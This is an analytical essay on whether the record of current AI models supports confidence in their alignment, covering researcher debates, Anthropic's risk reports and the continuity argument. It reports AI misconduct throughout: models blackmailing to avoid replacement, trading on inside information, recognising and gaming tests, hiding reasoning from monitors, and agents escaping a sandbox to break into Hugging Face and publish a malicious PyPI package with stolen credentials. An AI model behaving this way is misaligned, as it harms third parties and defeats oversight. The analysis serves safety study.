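| Models improve in small steps, so developers can correct mistakes | Mechanism, backed by a record | Progress up to early 2026 |

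### A record of good behaviour

Garriga-Alonso describes current models as nice and somewhat naive, and finds it hard to make them dishonest through instructions alone. In a well-known counterexample, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had a model play a stock trader under pressure from its managers, and the model traded on inside information. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had inferred that the managers wanted this but preferred not to say so. That reading fits the rate of misbehaviour, which went to nearly 0 per cent when the instructions strongly discouraged such trades and nearly 100 per cent when they strongly encouraged them.

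Garriga-Alonso's evidence is mixed. In one experiment, using a lie detector during training cut a model's rate of lying from 25 to 5 per cent. But a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) found that, without specific training, larger models were not consistently better at resisting them. Garriga-Alonso calls that result "basically a wash".

One objection is that models have not tried to take over because they are too weak to succeed. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide a plan to take over. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and nobody has found such a plan in one.

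This is a good reply, but its strength depends on q, the chance of seeing a clean record even if the danger is real. If a model with such a plan would reveal it nine times in ten, q is 0.1, and a clean record multiplies the odds that there is no plan by ten. If the model would keep the plan out of its written reasoning nine times in ten, q is 0.9, and a clean record raises those odds by only about 11%.

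The value of q has probably risen over 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding shows that a model is hiding anything. But a clean chain of thought from a late-2026 model is weaker evidence than one from 2025, and Garriga-Alonso's record comes from 2025.

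The description of models as nice also needs qualifying. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Six months of better scores

In early 2025 Leike wrote a worried memo to colleagues at Anthropic. The first models to receive a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests and lied, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Leike now says the memo looks wrong in hindsight.

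Leike changed his mind mainly because of a series of automated audits. Anthropic gives one AI a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and has it try to get the model being tested to misbehave. Another AI then grades the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on these audits than the two Claude models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

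The trend covers only three release dates, so many different curves would fit it. Leike does not extrapolate the trend to systems more capable than people. Leike had doubted that developers could keep misbehaviour under control while increasing reinforcement learning, and now claims that they have. Six months of results are useful evidence for that claim.

The scores could also be too good because a model recognises that it is being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda says that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment on Anthropic's tests, in part because it had become much better at spotting them. For the next model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was making the model suspect tests, and the finished model suspected them less and behaved better. Leike reasonably concludes that test awareness explains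 only a small part of the improvement, but cannot vouch for other companies' models.

### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Leike relies most on how well simple fixes worked. After Anthropic added new training data, the rate at which Claude blackmailed people in tests fell to almost zero. A fix like this could have made the model better in general or just taught it to pass one test.

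Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to tell the two apart. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and tested how often each one misbehaved. The tests gave Claude a goal in a fictional setting and a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
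|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 10,000 situations like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice in the last row used only 3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 85 million in the row above. It also resembled the tests least, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet the model trained on it did best on a broader audit. Training on situations like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on audits the training had not imitated. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while removing little of it.

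This affects how to read Leike's trend. Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on situations like the tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored zero without such training, so its score is much better evidence that Anthropic had fixed more than the model's behavior on one test.

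Another experiment trained a model on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This training cut the model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. The benefit of the documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, but this was an easy test because the reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless.

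*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harder test. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose to behave well, a second copy on the same number in which AIs choose to behave badly, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most tests in ordinary conversation, the two copies trained on documents about AI scored about the same, and at least as well as the copy trained on none. The copy trained on bad examples scored higher on a test of concern for human well-being, though the one trained on good examples was less likely to blackmail. When the models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, their scores did not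 differ significantly on average.

The results are compatible. Anthropic's documents described the character of the model being trained and gave reasons, while OpenAI's were invented scenarios about other AIs. OpenAI also suggests it may have used too little text or added it too late. But the comparison does not show whether good behaviour survives a lot of training aimed at something else, which companies are doing more and more of.

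*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence that known faults can be fixed. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Here too, Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

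By December 2026 Lindsey judged that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgment is hard to dismiss because it comes from the company with the most encouraging results.

It also matters how different the new situations are from those in training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares most tests to training a network on pictures of forks and then showing it another fork of similar design. Moving from being a chatbot to running the world is more like showing it a two-pronged wooden fork from below, through a glass table.

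### Reasons to expect the record to continue

Regulators approved the Boeing 777 for long flights over water before it had carried passengers, because its makers understood why engines shut down. Optimists about alignment similarly offer mechanisms that would explain why models behave well, and these could justify more confidence than the models' record alone.

Belrose and Pope base their claim that AI is easy to control on how networks are trained. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the network's performance, and makes all the changes together. Their boldest claim about this method, quoted by Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, is that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent would find the circuitry that holds the plan and turn it into something that improves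 performance. By comparison, parents can only reward and punish a child from outside, yet most children still turn out reasonably well.

Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so this kind of clean-up does not happen in every learning system. Byrnes expects future AI to learn more like brains do and thinks the essay would not apply to it. Belrose replies that the argument covers any AI whose developers can directly adjust its internals. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* also objects that having all the weights is very different from understanding them.

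Gradient descent can remove a hidden plan, but only if the plan makes the network do worse in training. A plan that stays inactive and uses little of the network's capacity may barely reduce its performance.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The networks got almost every training example right and did no better than chance on the rest, so near-perfect performance in training does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. But when the researchers trained a network in the ordinary way, it got 98.5 per cent of new examples right, even though many of the bad networks differed from it only slightly. Ordinary training therefore strongly tends to find networks that also work on new examples, at least those of the same kind.

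A second mechanism is that models absorb human values from what people write. As recently as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever learn such values, because the most impressive systems learned by trial and error in games. Language models are first trained on an enormous amount of text about kindness, honesty and harm, before developers start shaping their behaviour. Garriga-Alonso thinks that, as a result, training easily pushes models into good behaviour and they tend to return to it.

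Kutasov and colleagues' results support part of this, since 3 million tokens of advice would hardly have worked so well on a network that did not already understand them. But models are also trained on stories about murderous computers, and a model that understands human values can use that understanding to play a villain as well as to behave well. Nearly all of the safety training for the two Claude models released in May 2025 consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when Claude acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from such stories about how AIs behave. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

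The third mechanism is gradual development. Garriga-Alonso argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models cost a great deal to build, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. Developers can therefore fail many times and learn from each mistake. Leike also expects safeguards to improve step by step as models do. This supports a continuity argument, the inference that a new model is probably safe because earlier models made in a similar way showed no serious problem.

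Airlines extended their flights over water in this way, which worked partly because a single engine shutdown was easy to notice and rarely fatal. Blackmail in a fictional test is a similar warning, but a model that successfully concealed its aims would give none, so having many chances to correct it would not help. The steps may also get larger, as Leike acknowledges, because AI has begun to automate AI research and capabilities might soon improve much faster.

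### What present success leaves out

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, accepts most of the record that optimists cite but disagrees with them about what it shows. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, considers most current models pretty well aligned and would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's considered values over an average person's.

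Today a person can read what a model did and decide whether it was acceptable. Researchers use these judgments as ground truth to find faults, try fixes and see whether the fixes worked. They cannot do this if a system's actions are too complex for anyone to follow. Every success in the optimists' record comes from the period when people could check what models did.

In early 2024 Hubinger listed three ways training might produce a dangerously misaligned model and gave a probability of catastrophe for each. The least likely was pretraining alone, which Hubinger put at 5–10 per cent. Hubinger has since lowered that to 1–5 per cent, because much larger networks still only predict text and do not pursue goals.

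The next, at 10–15 per cent, was that reinforcement learning would bring out a bad character from the many a network can imitate. This has happened, but it was easy to catch because the models wrote out their bad reasoning and behaved like film villains. A weak model is poor at imitating a superintelligent AI, so training does not favour that character. Hubinger expects that as models improve, training will favour characters based on the model's best guess at how a real superintelligence would act, and a misaligned character of this kind could be much better at hiding.

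Hubinger's greatest worry, at 20–25 per cent, was training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Success at such tasks rewards gathering money and influence, and with enough training the model may become an agent with lasting goals of its own. If those goals differ from its developers', it has a reason to behave well until training is over, so that nobody changes its goals. Once it does this, good results in training no longer push its goals in any direction. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that companies had barely begun such training, so the absence of such agents was not yet informative.

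A commenter on Hubinger's post replied that researchers have learned something about the hard part by building highly intelligent systems that do not optimise ruthlessly. The commenter argued that turning models with such a benign starting point into schemers would take a great deal of further selection. This is a fair objection to the view that intelligence always brings ruthlessness, but it does not establish how much selection would produce schemers, which nobody has measured.

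Dalrymple's change of mind divides the odds of extinction by about 8 if the estimate fell from 40 per cent to 8, and by 19 if it fell from 50 to 5. If the good behaviour of current models were the only reason for the change, that behaviour would have to be 8 to 19 times as likely in a safe world as in one heading for extinction. If Hubinger is right that the serious problems come later, models would behave about equally well today in both worlds, and their behaviour should hardly change the estimate. Another reason for Dalrymple's change was the hope that weaker, trusted AI systems can help people oversee stronger ones.

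### Where the optimists agree with Hubinger

Leike agrees that alignment so far has been "on easy mode", because people can still understand what models produce. When they no longer can, Leike expects that improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, was pleasantly surprised by early methods of overseeing AI with AI, but told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" with very superhuman models. Despite their good results, Kutasov and colleagues also say that aligning superintelligent systems is an unsolved problem.

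*Returning to ARC* adds that nobody knows when monitoring and control methods will fail, and that they may well all fail at about the same point, when people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out.

Garriga-Alonso is the most confident of the group and expects each aligned model to help supervise the next, but admits to some doubt.

Leike hopes that people will never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They would only need to build a model that they can trust and that matches them at alignment research, and that model would then solve the harder problem. People could still follow such a model's work. Hubinger supports this plan but warns that making the automated researcher trustworthy may already require solving some of the hard problems, and that there may not be enough time at the end.

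A reader of Leike's essay raised an objection that also applies to using one model to oversee another. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but copies or close relatives of one model would tend to make the same mistakes and miss the same ones when checking each other. The second check would then add much less than it seemed to, as with two safety arguments that fail together.

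Leike wrote early in 2026 that models were not yet really superhuman, but in mathematics that has changed. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, points out that an AI aligned only by current methods has proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing much harm. Halberstadt does not expect those methods to work on a superintelligence, but thinks they may last until some descendant of today's models can solve alignment. This is encouraging, but mathematicians can check a proof line by line even if they could not have found it. A proposed solution to alignment would be much harder to check, because it would have to include a claim about how a new system will behave in conditions nobody has tried.

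### Do forecasts of catastrophe rest on anything firmer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs made by anything like current methods will end up with alien preferences, and that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, objects that they support this mainly by an analogy with evolution: natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans invented contraception. It also objects that they offer no theory that data could refute.

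The analogy treats evolution as a natural experiment in training minds. As with cosmic rays and colliders, the comparison is evidence only to the extent that the two processes match, and these differ in important ways. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on AI scheming, notes that our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness that could have become a motive, whereas a language model does have concepts of what people value. Developers can also test how a model behaves in new conditions before releasing it, and evolution included no such test for humans. The human case shows that a training process can produce minds whose goals differ from its target, but it is weak evidence of how often, or how badly, this happens with neural networks.

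Pessimists also use counting arguments. A schemer is an AI that behaves well only to gain power later. It could have almost any ultimate goal, because nearly every goal would give it a reason to behave well for now, while an honest AI needs much more specific goals. They conclude that there are more possible schemers than honest AIs, so training will probably produce a schemer unless there is a reason to expect otherwise.

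Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 problems out of 100 million. There are 19,999 possible sums, so of all the ways of answering that get those 992 problems right, only 1 in 19,999 also gets a given new problem right, and about 1 in 10⁴³ gets ten given new problems right. By this count, the network should memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but such networks do learn to add.

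Both arguments assume that training is equally likely to pick any of the possibilities. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The possibilities also need not be equally likely. For example, a die can in principle come to rest at any angle, but it practically never stops on a corner.

The parody shows that simple counting gives no good reason to expect scheming. Belrose and Pope also conclude that little reason to worry about schemers remains, but this does not follow. New addition problems are the same kind as the old ones, while the fear about AI concerns conditions unlike those in training. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks often do well on moderately different data too, but a model that can act without supervision for the first time may be in a very different situation. Hubinger's argument about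 long tasks also gives a reason why training might favour schemers, and it does not depend on counting.

Soares also proposes a mechanism, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities begin to work across many new fields, its alignment fails to keep up, and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Nobody has observed this. Soares does not specify how capable the AI must be before this happens, so another year without a sharp left turn is only weak evidence against the idea.

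Forecasts of catastrophe also lack a physical bound. They rest on an analogy and on mechanisms that researchers have seen at most in mild forms, and they extrapolate at least as far as the optimists' claims do. The lack of a bound doesn't make AI dangerous, either. No law of physics stops a guide dog from leading its owner into traffic, but people reasonably trust guide dogs because trainers have tested them on the streets where they will work. Without a bound, people have to rely on this kind of evidence and judge how far it applies.

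Carlsmith complains that some pessimists want to learn from every alignment failure but not from the successes. This is inconsistent with probability theory. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a method of building AI is dangerous. They put the probability of a serious incident within a year at 50 per cent if the method is dangerous and 10 per cent if it is not. An incident should raise their estimate of the danger to 68 per cent, and a year without one should lower it to 19 per cent. The same holds for optimists. Anyone who became more hopeful when Claude stopped blackmailing people in tests should have become somewhat less hopeful when it broke into real computers.

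## How do AI companies argue that their present models are low-risk?

Leike and Hubinger wrote about alignment in general, but a company with a new model has to decide whether that model is safe enough to use. Since 2025, Anthropic has published its reasons in a series of risk reports. The reports are a good test case because Anthropic sets out its premises and rates the result.

The reports cover several dangers, including biological weapons. The one that concerns alignment is that a model could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research at Anthropic might alter the results.

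Anthropic began with a trial report in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk from the models then in use. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the current version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed in April for a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

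| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |
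| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Low |

### The continuity argument

From the start, Anthropic meant its verdicts to reach beyond the models it had examined. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the pilot. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its verdict also applied to future models within a stated scope. The April update sets out the reasoning, which has six steps:

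1. Earlier Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, could not reliably hide a coherent harmful goal across a huge number of conversations.
2. If one of them had been pursuing such a goal, people would therefore have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw any.
4. So Anthropic's way of making models tends to produce models without such goals.
5. Anthropic made the new model in a broadly similar way.
6. So the new model probably has no such goal either.

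A coherent goal is one the model pursues consistently across many situations. Bad behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances is a separate worry.

The argument uses the good behaviour of older models, which were too weak to fake it, as evidence about the training process that also produced the new model. It therefore doesn't depend on trusting the new model's own behaviour, which the model might be able to fake.

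The relevant number of trials is therefore the number of models, not conversations. A million good conversations with one model are evidence about that model, but only a single trial of the process that made it. If ten earlier models all turned out well, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 26 per cent on how often the process produces a dangerous model. If a dangerous model would have been detected only half the time, the limit rises to 52 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but ten models are too few to show that the risk is very low.

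Besides the record, Anthropic also cited in February an audit of Opus 4.6's behaviour, reasons to think the model could not have undermined the audit, and evidence that it was poor at complex reasoning without writing its thoughts down. METR (2026) agreed with the February rating but thought several supporting claims were weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

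In April, Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been on their predecessors. It still counted the argument as some evidence, since the argument held for the parts of development that matter most for alignment. Anthropic had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose, and small changes to its normal training had not readily produced subtle misalignment. But it gave those experiments less weight too, because they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much less capable.

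Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but rated the risk higher than before. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports the company's explanation, which compares the model to a mountain guide. Climbers hire the most skilled guides for the most dangerous climbs, so a trip with a better guide is not always safer.

### A limit on what models can hide

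The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a more elaborate structure. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is

chance that it exists × harm it would do × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then makes eight claims to show that the total is small. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine human oversight unnoticed.

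Claim 1 works somewhat like a first-principles bound. A model that cannot keep a plan secret cannot carry out a secret plan, so the claim holds even if nobody knows the model's goals. But the limit comes from tests of particular models, not from a physical law such as conservation of energy, which holds for a bomb of any size. Claim 1 becomes less likely to hold as models become more capable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

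Tests of ability also become less informative as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Axios also reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Once a company can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do harm, it has to delay the model's release or find another argument that it is safe.

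If Claim 1 stopped being true, the continuity argument would weaken gradually. The last models that were too weak to hide their goals would still be evidence about how Anthropic trains models, but newer models would add little to that evidence, and each release would be further removed from those earlier models.

Several of the other claims would fail along with Claim 1. Anthropic acknowledges this, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in a review (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). As an invented example, suppose that if Claim 1 is true, a model has a 1 in 100 chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and safeguards have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to stop it. The risk is then 1 in 1,000. If Claim 1 is false, suppose those chances rise to 1 in 10 and 9 in 10. A 5 per cent chance that Claim 1 is false would then raise the overall risk to about 1 in 180, and most of that risk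 would come from the possibility that this one shared premise is false.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

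The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it announced three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left a connection open when setting up the tests. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

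Anthropic first said that Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation, because Claude had written this in its reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless.

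The incidents most weakened the second step of the continuity argument, that people would have noticed warning signs. Claude did not try to hide what it had done, yet nobody at Anthropic noticed until another company's disclosure prompted a search. A member of Congress asked in a letter whether Anthropic could confirm that these three incidents were the only ones (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The first search had missed a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It had already happened when Anthropic rated Opus 4.6 in February and when METR was somewhat reassured by the model's weeks of public use without problems.

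In Anthropic's defence, these tests took place in a partner's environment, and the company monitored its own internal systems more closely. It has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no other incident as severe. The record is therefore better than it was in February, although it now depends on one Claude model recognising misbehaviour by others.

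The incidents also weakened the case for predicting a model's behaviour from how Anthropic made the model. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an outlier, but training may produce others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, had compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, which the company rated as very low risk, and found no new worrying properties. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same network with different safeguards, and six days later Anthropic revealed what Mythos 5 had done. Opus 5 later did better than Mythos 5 in the simulation, so the comparison did no harm. But when a company bases a new model's risk rating on an earlier model's, any mistake in the earlier rating carries over.

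### How rare were the incidents?

The three incidents announced in July occurred in 6 of about 141,000 runs, or roughly 1 in 23,500. But most of those runs probably never put the model in a similar position, with a real target within reach and no way to finish the task as assigned.

Britain's AI Security Institute got a very different figure when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope, in ways that affected real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs, or about 1 in 5. The two figures do not count exactly the same behaviour, but the gap between them shows how much such figures depend on which runs count as tests. NASA's count of 112 safe shuttle flights was misleading for the same reason.

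Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because the models were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products and had been told to attack computers.

The conclusion of the continuity argument still holds in a narrow form. Each Claude model was working alone on the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of any further goal. Anthropic had also described milder forms of the same recklessness before. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to dismiss because so many agents took part, but METR thought their main motive was probably to learn how the evaluation was scored. The break-in involved another company's models, so it is only indirect evidence about Claude, but it made Anthropic less confident in what it had inferred from its own attempts to train misaligned models.

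Anthropic has a partial explanation for this kind of behaviour. In safety work it described in August, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic can therefore look for faulty training tasks and reduce them. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems.

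This is the kind of understanding that helped Boeing with the 777, but it is much less complete. Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and some faulty tasks still get through its checks.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026), which had mistakenly given the risk rating as "low" instead of "very low". Seven weeks later, in its August report, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low".

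In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic still thought that its eight claims probably supported a risk level of "very low", but it chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, Anthropic kept roughly the same estimate of the risk if its argument is sound, but raised its estimate of the chance that the argument is flawed. Few of the people who gave assurances in the earlier cases allowed for the chance that their own arguments were flawed.

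Another part of the August report shows why the allowance is sensible. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known biological or chemical weapon as very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found that filters meant to prevent this had been off for its contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic retrospectively changed the February rating to "low". The original reasoning may have been good, but it assumed a safeguard was running when part of it was not.

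Mowshowitz thinks the risk from misalignment is at least low and is inclined to call it medium. It is hard to say who is right, because these terms have no strict definition. The FAA set numerical limits on engine shutdowns that anyone could check, but no comparable number separates "very low" from "low", and no count of incidents would automatically change the rating.

Mowshowitz also became slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading Anthropic's arguments, because he had expected stronger ones. This response is reasonable. A company has every reason to make the strongest safety case it can, so if its case is weaker than expected, a stronger one may not exist.

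### What the rating covers

Anthropic's rating covers only catastrophes that a misaligned model causes through its own actions. It excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse by people, and harms far too small to count as catastrophes, such as a break-in at one security company. A model rated "low" can therefore still do serious damage.

Anthropic concentrates on eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping from the company's control. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with these eight is weak evidence that the company can handle a danger nobody listed, especially if it designed its safeguards for those eight. Castle Bravo's designers had the same problem when their list of nuclear reactions omitted one that increased the bomb's yield.

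The evidence comes largely from tests and monitored use, which can give different results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, but saw its most worrying behaviour only afterwards. Some problems appear only in long tasks with access to real networks, and such tasks are hard to reproduce in a day.

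A test record is weaker evidence still if the model can recognise tests. If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests, the rule of three implies that it would seriously misbehave in at most about 0.3 per cent of similar situations. But if it recognised 990 of those tests and would have behaved well in them regardless, only the other ten count as evidence, and the limit rises to 26 per cent.

Anthropic argues that models' ability to recognise tests only partly undermines its audits. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerous, because a dangerous model has a reason to behave differently when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz is right, because a clean record is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have been unlikely to produce one.

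The summer's incidents complicate this further, because Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the case, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore does not show whether they would have done the same to real systems.

### Who has checked?

Outsiders have checked Anthropic's reasoning more thoroughly than its facts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only the report can find a gap in its argument but cannot discover, for example, that a filter was off. Anthropic has agreed to give METR much wider access for the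 break-ins, including to transcripts and staff.

Anthropic's lines of defence may also fail together. In April it separately estimated the chance that a model would attempt something harmful and the chance that monitoring and security would fail to stop it. Later it tested several kinds of monitor on the summer's incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, but one kind that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because it made the same mistake as the model about whether the systems were real. Multiplying the two chances would therefore understate the risk.

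### Doubts inside the companies

Anthropic has kept its risk rating at "low" since August. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 referred readers to the August report for the reasons. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the alignment risk section of the next card as a "delta", meaning a list of changes to an existing assessment. This saves work, but it makes each new rating depend on the older ones.

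Later that month Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

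These accounts do not directly contradict the published ratings, which mostly concern earlier or less powerful models. They are also opinions, and Axios did not measure how many staff held them. But unlike outsiders, the employees can see how the newest models behave, and their accounts are a reason to doubt that the "low" rating will still apply to the next generation.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal would not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Its August report supports the first point, because Anthropic considers a catastrophe more likely to begin with a model working inside the company than with one its customers use.

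## Could anything serve as a physical limit for neural networks?

A company whose safety case rests on tests of one model has to repeat much of the work for the next one. A physical limit would also cover models not yet built, as the energy balance in LA-602 covered much larger bombs. Physics does limit computing, but those limits are far too loose to help make a safety case.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the minimum energy for 10²⁶ operations would be about 80 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car's battery holds. Real chips use something like 10⁻¹² joules per operation, or nearly 30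 million kilowatt-hours for the same number of operations. They could become hundreds of thousands of times more efficient before reaching Landauer's limit.

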